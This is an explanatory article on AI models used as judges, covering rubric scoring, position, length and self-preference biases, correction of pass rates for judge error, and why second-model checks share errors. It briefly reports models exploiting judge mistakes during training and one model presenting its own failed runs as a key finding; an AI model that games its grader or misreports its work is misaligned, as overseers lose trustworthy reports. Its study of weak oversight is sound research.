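A developer can send the judge a rubric's criteria all at once or one at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tried both but mainly sent them one at a time. This guards against the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the ratings on the others. Some rubrics use a score instead of a yes or no. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an early study of AI judges, used a scale from one to five and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gives 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%, the final score is 4.4.

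The judge can also choose between two answers to the same question. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), for instance, judges returned the number of the better answer and a short reason. Repeated comparisons give a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. Comparisons generally give more stable results than scores, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). But a win rate doesn't show whether either answer is right, since the better of two wrong answers also wins.

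A reference answer makes the judge's job easier. If the judge's prompt gives "2 June" as the answer, the judge only has to decide whether the reply means the same thing, without counting the days. A simple program could match identical dates, but a judge can also recognise "the second of June" or "a month from delivery, less a day". However, if the reference is wrong, the judge will mark right answers as wrong, and many questions have no reference answer.

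### Where developers use judges

AI judges score many benchmarks whose answers are too varied for an answer key, including leaderboards that rank chatbots. They also supply the scores for reinforcement learning, where the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as a later section explains. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a judge can pick the best of several answers before the user sees any of them. Companies also use judges to monitor released products, for example by estimating each week what share of a chatbot's replies break a rule.

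The main attraction of AI judges is their low price. Feng and colleagues timed 20 graduate-level researchers comparing pairs of answers. A comparison took them 7.3 minutes when the answers differed clearly and 10.4 minutes when they were similar. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, the lower-priced models of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek cost between about 0.04 and 0.4 US cents per verdict. "Decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer without writing text, cost far less still. One of them, Jev, judged all 5,003 items for about six cents and was often as accurate as the language models.

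### Position, length and irrelevant labels

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counting how often the verdicts contradict each other. Feng and colleagues did this with 1,120 pairs and three small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%.

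Some of these contradictions are random, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Their direction helps to distinguish randomness from position bias. Suppose a judge contradicts itself on 30 of 100 pairs. If it chose the answer shown first both times in 27 of them, it has a position bias. If it chose the answer shown first in 15 and the answer shown second in the other 15, the order made no systematic difference. In either case, a developer can run each comparison in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie, which doubles the cost.

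Feng and colleagues tested 13 models in 2025 and found that larger ones were more consistent. Even the best two, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted themselves on nearly a quarter of the difficult pairs. Those pairs came from a single model, so the answers were close in quality, as they usually are in training. Asking the judge to write its own criteria before comparing the answers reduced the inconsistency by about 16%. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself.

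That habit is an extreme form of length bias, a tendency to rate longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. A direct test is to pad an answer with sentences that repeat its content and see whether the score rises. The benchmark AlpacaEval, which Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) mention in *Metric Match*, instead uses regression to estimate how much length affects the verdicts and then removes that effect. This can overcorrect, because an answer may be longer for a good reason. If most chatbots leave out a necessary warning, an answer that includes it will be longer, and the correction may take away some of the credit it deserves. The padding test avoids this problem because the content stays the same.

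Judges can also respond to information unrelated to the answer. Marioriyad and colleagues labelled one answer in each pair as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. On creative writing, where a newer date doesn't make an answer more trustworthy as it might in science, the labels moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the date in its explanations. These are old models, and each test used only 100 pairs, but the omission is a reason not to rely on a judge's explanation to learn what determined its verdict.

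### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. In the early study that used the five-point scale, if a judge gave its own summary 3.0 and another model's summary of the same article 2.0, its preference score for the other summary was 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. Any score below 0.5 counted as favouring its own work. But 0.4 may be a fair result if the judge's own summary was better, so a test of self-preference has to hold quality fixed.

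Yang and colleagues tried to do this for 20 models. Each model answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. The researchers measured how often each model, acting as a judge, chose its own answer from such a pair. They then subtracted a baseline, measured on pairs in which the judge had written neither answer, to remove the effects of position and general style preferences. They also excluded judges that couldn't reliably pick the better answer when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart, since a judge that guesses would look unbiased.

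More capable models were not generally less biased. Some that easily told good answers from bad ones still favoured their own answers when the quality was equal. The bias fell by 31.5% on average when the models compared the answers on one criterion at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, instead of giving an overall verdict.

The weak point of this method is that AI judges also decided which answers were equally good. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. Averaging the two scores reduces the noise, but some of the pairs classified as equal must have been unequal. Three human experts sorted a sample of difficult cases by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic classification of pairs 79.8% of the time.

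A model may prefer its own output to equally good work without recognising it as its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that the model may instead favour familiar text, or may favour the same style when writing and when judging. The cause matters little to someone whose work is being graded. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a hiring experiment in which models preferred résumés they had generated to ones written by people, even when the researchers controlled for content quality. The abstract reports a bias of 68% to 88%, depending on the model. An applicant who wrote their own résumé could therefore lose to an equally qualified one who used the same model as the employer.

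Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has found models preferring their own output even when the human alternative was better. The group tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In the October 2026 round, six models did 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each score is the share of rubric items the output met, judged by the standards that apply to Epoch's employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models scored 65%. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

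*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models given the test in November met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, models preferred their own output to better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

If Epoch's staff were right that the human's work was better, the quality of the AI's work can't explain the preference for it. But the staff were judging by their own house standards, and people may favour their colleagues' work much as models favour their own. It is also hard to tell from such a comparison whether a model favours its own writing or AI writing in general. Researchers would have to give the judge another model's output as well to find out.

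### How well judges match people

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a broad recent test of accuracy, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judges. The models did best on yes-or-no criteria. They agreed with a teaching assistant 76% to 79% of the time on whether students' chemistry answers contained required points, and with the majority of human raters 70% to 80% of the time on whether chatbots' health advice met set criteria.

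The results varied much more on scales with several levels. The table shows how often a rating exactly matched the rounded average of the human ratings.

| Material | The three AI judges | One human rater against the others | A guess without reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Essays by language learners** | 14–30% | 51% | – |
| **Whole conversations with chatbots** | 47–57% | 65% | – |
| **AI assistants' replies** | 39–55% | – | 60% |
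| **Answers to questions from Reddit** | 65–72% | 55% | 68% |

Some of these results look worse when compared with the last column. For the assistants' replies, always giving the same ratings would have matched people's more often than any of the three judges did. For the Reddit questions, the judges seem to have outdone the human raters, but so did a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. None of the judges was significantly better than that rule.

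The poor result for essays may partly reflect how agreement was measured. Almost half of the human averages for the essays fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. The judges also gave lower ratings than people on most of the scales. A judge that ranks essays well but is slightly stricter than the raters will seldom match their scores exactly. A rank correlation, one of the measures Unell and colleagues discuss, compares only the order in which the judge and the human place the answers. A judge that gave every essay one point too few would therefore still have a perfect rank correlation. Such a judge can be used to decide which essay is better, but anyone using it to fail essays below a certain score would have to adjust the cut-off.

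### Why agreement is not accuracy

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the right answer, but those ratings are often unreliable. Feng and colleagues cite two well-known datasets in which human raters agreed with each other only 66% and 63% of the time. Yang and colleagues give 81% to 82% for the second dataset, MT-Bench, but that figure leaves out ties. A claim that an AI judge "agrees with people as often as people agree with each other" therefore depends on what counts as agreement.

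People also contradict themselves. Feng and colleagues gave human raters the same consistency test as the models, and the raters' verdicts on complex tasks were inconsistent for 33% of pairs. The best models were more consistent, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. Human raters also overlook subtle errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. People often accept AI output that is wrong, as earlier sections described, so a judge that always agreed with them would accept it too.

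The AI judge that agrees most often with human raters may not be the most accurate one. Suppose the raters are right about 80% of outputs. A judge that is always right agrees with them 80% of the time, while one that copies them agrees 100% of the time but is wrong about 20% of outputs. A judge that agrees with them 90% of the time could be anywhere from 70% to 90% accurate, depending on whether it disagrees on cases the raters got right or wrong.

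For a factual question, the solution is to compare the judge's verdicts with ground truth that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as the calendar in the kettle example. This gets expensive when experts have to establish the truth, and Unell and colleagues cite rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. For questions of taste, such as which of two stories is better, human preference may be the only standard, in which case the judge should match it.

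### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

An inaccurate judge can still give a good estimate of how many outputs are right, as long as its error rates are known. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It uses the catch rate *c* and the false-rejection rate *r*, which apply to AI judges as they do to people.

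Let *t* be the true share of right outputs. The judge passes right outputs at a rate of 1 − *r* and wrong ones at a rate of 1 − *c*, so the pass rate it reports, *q*, is

*q* = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)

Solving this for *t* gives

*t* = (*q* − 1 + *c*) ÷ (*c* − *r*)

If a judge passes 80% of outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the right ones, the share of outputs that are actually right depends heavily on *c*, the fraction of wrong outputs the judge catches. That share is 77% (0.50 ÷ 0.65) when *c* is 0.70 and 67% (0.30 ÷ 0.45) when *c* is 0.50. In the first case, 769 of 1,000 outputs are right and the judge passes 731 of them. It also passes 69 of the 231 wrong ones, for a total of 800.

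The raw pass rate can be too high or too low. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with *c* = 0.70 and *r* = 0.10, it is too high when fewer than 75% of outputs are right and too low when more are. The judge also makes models look more alike. With these values, a model that is right half the time gets a pass rate of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%, so a real difference of 40 points shrinks to 24. The real difference is multiplied by *c* − *r*, which is Youden's *J*.

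Using the correction requires estimates of *c* and *r*, which come from running the judge on a labelled set of outputs already known to be right or wrong, including enough wrong ones. The judge and its prompt must be the same as in the real evaluation, and the judge must be as likely to catch a wrong output in one set as in the other. The proportion of wrong outputs can differ between the sets, which is an advantage over corrections that subtract the judge's average error. Suppose half the outputs in the labelled set are right, and the judge has *c* = 0.70 and *r* = 0.05. It would pass 62.5% of that set, an error of 12.5 points. Subtracting 12.5 points from the 80% above would give 67.5%, when the true share of right outputs is 77%.

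The kinds of error in the labelled set do have to match those in the real outputs. Judges notice additions much more readily than omissions, as Fox and colleagues found with medical notes. If the labelled set contains mostly invented facts and the real outputs mostly leave things out, a judge could catch 70% of the errors in the labelled set but only 50% of those in the real outputs. The corrected estimate would then be 77% when the true figure is 67%.

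A similar problem arises when evaluators measure *c* and *r* once and use them for every model the judge grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes this shared calibration from calibrating the judge separately for each model. If a judge is more lenient towards its own output, shared rates will overcorrect some models and undercorrect others, and could rank them in the wrong order. Labelling some outputs from every model in the comparison is safer but costs more.

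The correction becomes unstable when the judge has little discernment. If *c* is only slightly larger than *r*, small errors in either rate change the answer a lot. If *c* equals *r*, the judge rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about quality and the formula divides by zero. The formula can also give impossible results. With *c* = 0.70 and *r* = 0.05, a pass rate of 97% would mean that 103% of outputs are right. Such a result is a sign that the estimated rates don't fit the data or that chance has pushed the pass rate up.

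The number of labelled outputs also limits precision, however many outputs the judge grades. In the example with a catch rate of 70%, labelling 100 right and 100 wrong outputs gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way, by Lee and colleagues' formula. People labelling 200 randomly chosen outputs without the judge would get about the same margin. With a catch rate of 50%, using the judge widens the margin to nearly 10 points, compared with 6.5 for people alone.

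Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong outputs is worth using for this purpose only if it is correct more than about 85% of the time on both, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are right. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbots, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. A company that grades the same product every week has a stronger case for using a judge, since it can reuse its labels for as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

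Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get more from scarce labels by estimating *t*, *c* and *r* together and keeping *c* and *r* within a range that the labelled data make plausible. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation, and it cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Because judges can be better on some outputs than on others, they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated the rates within each group, which cut the error by up to about 30%.

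Like a benchmark score, a corrected pass rate doesn't show which outputs are wrong. In the example with an 80% pass rate, 69 of the 800 outputs the judge accepts are wrong if it catches 70% of wrong outputs, and 167 are wrong if it catches 50%.

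## Why a second model often misses the same errors

An AI judge that catches 80% of errors misses the other 20%. One remedy is to send everything it accepts to a second judge. If the second judge also misses 20% of errors, and does so independently of the first, only 4% of errors get past both (0.20 × 0.20). A third such judge would leave less than 1%.

Independence means that the errors the first judge missed are no harder for the second judge than any others. This is unlikely if some errors are hard for any model to spot, or if both judges learned from similar text. The correlation *ρ* measures the overlap. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both judges miss exactly the same errors. If each judge misses a share *m* of errors, the share that both miss is

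*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 20% and *ρ* at 0.7, this comes to 4% + 11.2%, or 15.2%. The table shows what happens to 100 errors at other correlations.

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Missed by both judges | Missed by the first but caught by the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.7 | 15.2 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

A second judge also rejects some correct outputs. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs, these mistakes also have a correlation of 0.7, and an output has to pass both judges. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, the second judge would catch two or three more errors and reject about 26 more correct outputs.

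*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a version of the formula for judges with different miss rates. It shows that the second judge's miss rate matters as well as its independence. If the first judge misses 20% of errors, adding a second that also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves 12 of every 100 errors undetected. Adding a more independent judge (correlation 0.2) that misses half of all errors leaves 14.

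### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors. The study used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, it took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong option. Overall agreement would have been a poor measure of shared errors, since two good models agree mostly because both are right.

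On the second leaderboard, every question has three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. They did so 60% of the time on average. On the first, where most questions have nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. These percentages describe how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, whereas *ρ* describes how often they go wrong on the same questions.

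Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the reason two models give the same wrong answer matters little to someone who relies on the second to catch the mistake.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with another measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. After adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, they found that mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which is evidence against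 the explanation that strong models fail only on the hardest questions, where every model makes the same mistake.

In tests, newer models' errors also overlap a lot. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports that across 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error correlation was 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.46 against 0.53 on the easier mix).

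Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%, so pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole group fails together. No vote among the models could have produced a right answer to those 17 problems. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a problem that no model can solve. The results show that overlap in errors persists in 2026 models, but not whether it is still growing with capability.

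Models' errors seem to be more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions have correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

The correlation of 0.7 in the opening example is therefore high for two different models answering questions with known answers. In these results, a correlation of about 0.4 is more typical. At that level, the second judge catches nearly half of the errors the first one missed, which is useful but well below the four fifths it would catch if the two judges' errors were independent.

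### How a judge's own mistakes distort its scores

Shared mistakes also affect how judges rank other models. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the judge model's own answers as the answer key for the others. A model gets credit for a wrong answer if the judge made the same mistake, and gets no credit for a right answer if the judge got the question wrong.

Suppose a judge model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and each of the other models gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60% of the questions they both miss.

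| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| **Right, and the judge is right** | 550 | 780 |
| **Right, but the judge is wrong** | 50 | 120 |
| **Same wrong answer as the judge** | 90 | 48 |
| **True score** | 60% | 90% |
| **Score from the judge** | 64% | 82.8% |

The weaker model gains 90 undeserved points and loses 50 deserved ones. The stronger model gains 48 undeserved points and loses 120 deserved ones, because it is often right where the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that real models used as judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A company that uses last year's best model to grade this year's would therefore tend to underestimate the improvement.

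A judge that reads a whole answer, instead of comparing it with its own, might follow the reasoning and change its verdict. Goel and colleagues tested such judges by having nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. They measured true accuracy with a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B graded 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

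In a study by Goel and colleagues, all nine AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A leaderboard that excludes its judge from the ranking to avoid self-preference may therefore still favour models similar to that judge. The study is correlational, so it can't prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

### Juries of models

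Some developers ask several models to vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

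The jury's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But nobody knows in advance which judge will be best, and Kohli cites earlier research in which juries did better than their average member. A jury therefore gives some protection against choosing a bad judge. These items are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share.

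Asking the same model several times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by sampling one judge repeatedly. The correlations between votes were 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for those from the MiniMax family. Predictions of a jury's accuracy that assumed independent votes were typically off by eight or nine points. Accounting for the correlation reduced the error to less than one point.

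Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent votes would have. Yang and colleagues gave every member the same prompt, which may be one source of shared mistakes. Stronger judges reduced the biases described earlier but didn't remove them. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax judges'.

### Better producers make errors that are harder to catch

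The share of errors a checker catches also depends on which model made them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model check the solutions of all 15. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the checkers showed a similar decline. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the difference isn't merely due to strong models failing on different problems.

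Stronger models' errors seem to be harder to catch because they leave fewer visible signs. Weak models contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes, which a checker can see. A strong model might overlook one case at the start and then reason correctly from there, so the conclusion is wrong even though each step follows from the one before. Zhou and colleagues used an AI judge to look for surface errors, and it found fewer in the work of stronger models.

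A better producer can still be worth having. Suppose a weak model gets 40% of problems wrong and a strong one gets 10% wrong, with the catch rates above. Out of 1,000 problems, 128 of the weak model's errors would get past the checker, compared with 83 of the strong model's. The strong model makes a quarter as many errors, but about two thirds as many get past the checker. In one of the paper's comparisons, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

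A more powerful checker does not always help much more than a weaker one. When the model producing the answers was strong or the problems were very hard, GPT-4o improved the results little more than a small open model did. Hard problems also led checkers to reject more correct answers. Many checkers first solved the problem themselves, then compared their solution with the one they were checking. On hard problems, 39% of the false rejections involved a mistake in the checker's own solution.

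### When a model checks its own answer

The easiest way to get a second judgment is to have the model check its own answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. It defined the gain from a checker as the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model gets 60% of answers right and 75% of those the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

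Self-checking brought the smallest gains, checking by another model of the same family brought larger ones, and checking by a model of a different family brought the largest. A model accepted another model's wrong answers more readily when the two models' solutions were more similar. Training models to reason at length made them better at checking other families' work, but it also made them accept more of their own errors and gain less from self-checking.

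Part of the reason may be that reasoning models have already checked their work, which leaves little for an extra round of checking to find. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older model families.

Models can also miss an error in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed 14 models identical errors, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The models were on average 64.5% less successful when the error appeared to be their own. A model that reached the right answer 80 times out of 100 after a user's error would do so only about 28 times after its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of this gap, so the models must have had the knowledge to correct the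 errors.

That result makes self-checking look easier to fix than it is. Tsui inserted most of the errors, and many were trivial, such as 1 + 1 = 3. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The 14 models also weren't long-reasoning models, which produce words like "wait" without prompting.

Self-checking can fail by being too strict as well as too lenient. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a system in which one model answers, a reviewer accepts or rejects each answer, and the first model revises the rejected ones. When the model reviewed itself, it flagged more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and final accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family flagged fewer errors but did improve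 accuracy. Self-review took 6.6 rejections per useful correction, compared with 2.3 for the other reviewer.

The false rejections did little damage in this case because the model usually repeated its right answer. It did so after 15 of the 18 false rejections and switched to a wrong answer after the other three.

Users often paste an answer into a new chat, hoping that the model will be more critical without the earlier conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that this worked better than reviewing in the same session, but a reanalysis in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found no significant difference. The fresh session scored 28.6% and the old one 27.1% on a measure that combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how many of its reports are right. The reanalysis also cites a related experiment in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%.

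### Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

A model should be better at checking than producing in one situation, when it can recognise a fact but not recall it. Most people find it easier to recognise a name on a list than to recall it, and language models show a similar difference, called the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) studied where this gap comes from by training eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could tell whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure before they lost the ability to recognise it.

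The gap should therefore be widest for facts that appeared a few times in a model's training data, and absent for those that appeared very often or hardly at all. Davidson and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 with stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013. When it was given a score and asked whether it was right, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones.

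So a person who has two candidate scores, one of them true, gets better results by asking the model about each one than by asking it for the score. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only the true score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the false one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither, so the user can at least see that the verdicts don't settle the question.

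This advantage may not carry over to a model that checks its own answers. The researchers supplied the false scores, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one it already found likely. In support of this distinction, Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more on mathematics, logic puzzles and Sudoku than on knowledge questions. A solution to a mathematical problem or puzzle can be easier to check than to find, whereas checking an answer to a knowledge question takes much the same knowledge as answering it.

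Models have particular trouble checking facts that change. After Davidson and colleagues trained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Similarly, when tested on real music charts, which change every week, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A model acting as a judge may therefore approve an outdated price or job title that it would not have written itself. Making the models reason for longer did not close the gap, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

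### What makes a second check more independent

Lu and colleagues found clear gains from using a model from a different family, but Gorbett and colleagues found almost none. In Gorbett's experiment, using two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, while the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Accuracy varied so much between models that it mattered more than family.

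The two studies differ, however, in what the models judged. Lu and colleagues' checkers read solutions that another model had written, so a checker from the same family was reading its own style of reasoning. Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge fixed statements that neither had written, and took these figures from the models' internal activity rather than their written answers. A checker from a different family therefore seems more useful for reviewing a model's own work than for serving as a second judge of outside text.

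A developer can also measure how different models are instead of relying on brand names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with a file-compression program. If two models' replies compress much better together than separately, the replies share patterns. When juries of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for low similarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable juries chosen at random. The method needs no answer key, but the improvement is modest, and some of it probably comes from juries giving no answer when fewer than three members agreed.

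Changing the form of the task can make one model's errors less alike. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this on specifications, which state precisely what a computer program should do. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. When a model wrote them in two different languages, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

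Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two judges both accept both claims, they share an error. In the models' text answers, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the method. In the rest, at least one judge accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a confident right answer.

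All these methods still depend on the models' existing knowledge. If both judges have learned the same outdated fact, rewording the question may not help, but new information can. A trustworthy reference answer should reduce false rejections caused by a judge's own faulty solutions. It should also stop the judge from approving a mistake because it would have made the same one. The evidence for both effects is indirect.

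Search can provide information when no reference answer exists. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a judge that splits a text into individual facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and looks it up on the web. The main reason to expect this to reduce shared errors is that a search result can correct a falsehood that both models learned in training. But two judges that rely on the same mistaken web page will share its error.

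Other tools let a judge test an output instead of only reading it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes judges that search logs, query tables, run code and use mathematical solvers. A failed calculation is evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds.

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of checking whether an AI agent had completed 120 tasks on a computer. An AI judge, which read the record of the agent's actions and looked at screenshots, agreed with human reviewers on 95 tasks. A program written to inspect the resulting files and settings agreed with them on 113. The judge did worse partly because the decisive evidence, such as an earlier line of a log, often never appeared on the screen.

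## What AI reviewers catch in papers, citations and code

AI systems also review longer work, such as whole scientific papers, their reference lists and changes to large computer programs. Few studies report both the share of errors these reviewers catch and how many of their alarms are false.

For papers, researchers usually measure false alarms by the share of a reviewer's flags that are mistaken. They use this instead of the false-rejection rate *r* because nobody can count all the right statements in a paper. The two figures can be far apart. If a reviewer flags 20 of a paper's 500 statements and four of those flags are mistaken, 20% of its flags are false alarms, but it has rejected fewer than 1% of the right statements.

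Demand for AI reviewers comes from the growth in submissions. Conferences and journals ask experts to assess papers before publication (peer review). *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that ICLR, a leading AI conference, received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for 2026. Another, ICML, received 23,918 in 2026, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

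### Planted errors in papers

The usual test is to plant errors in good papers and see whether the reviewer finds them. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is one of the hardest versions. The researchers took papers accepted at ICML in 2025 and had a language model list each paper's main claims, then rewrite passages so that one claim no longer held. The same model then looked for the error, and the researchers discarded any it found. Only 7% of the errors written by GPT-5 remained after filtering. The finished benchmark has 713 altered papers with one error each.

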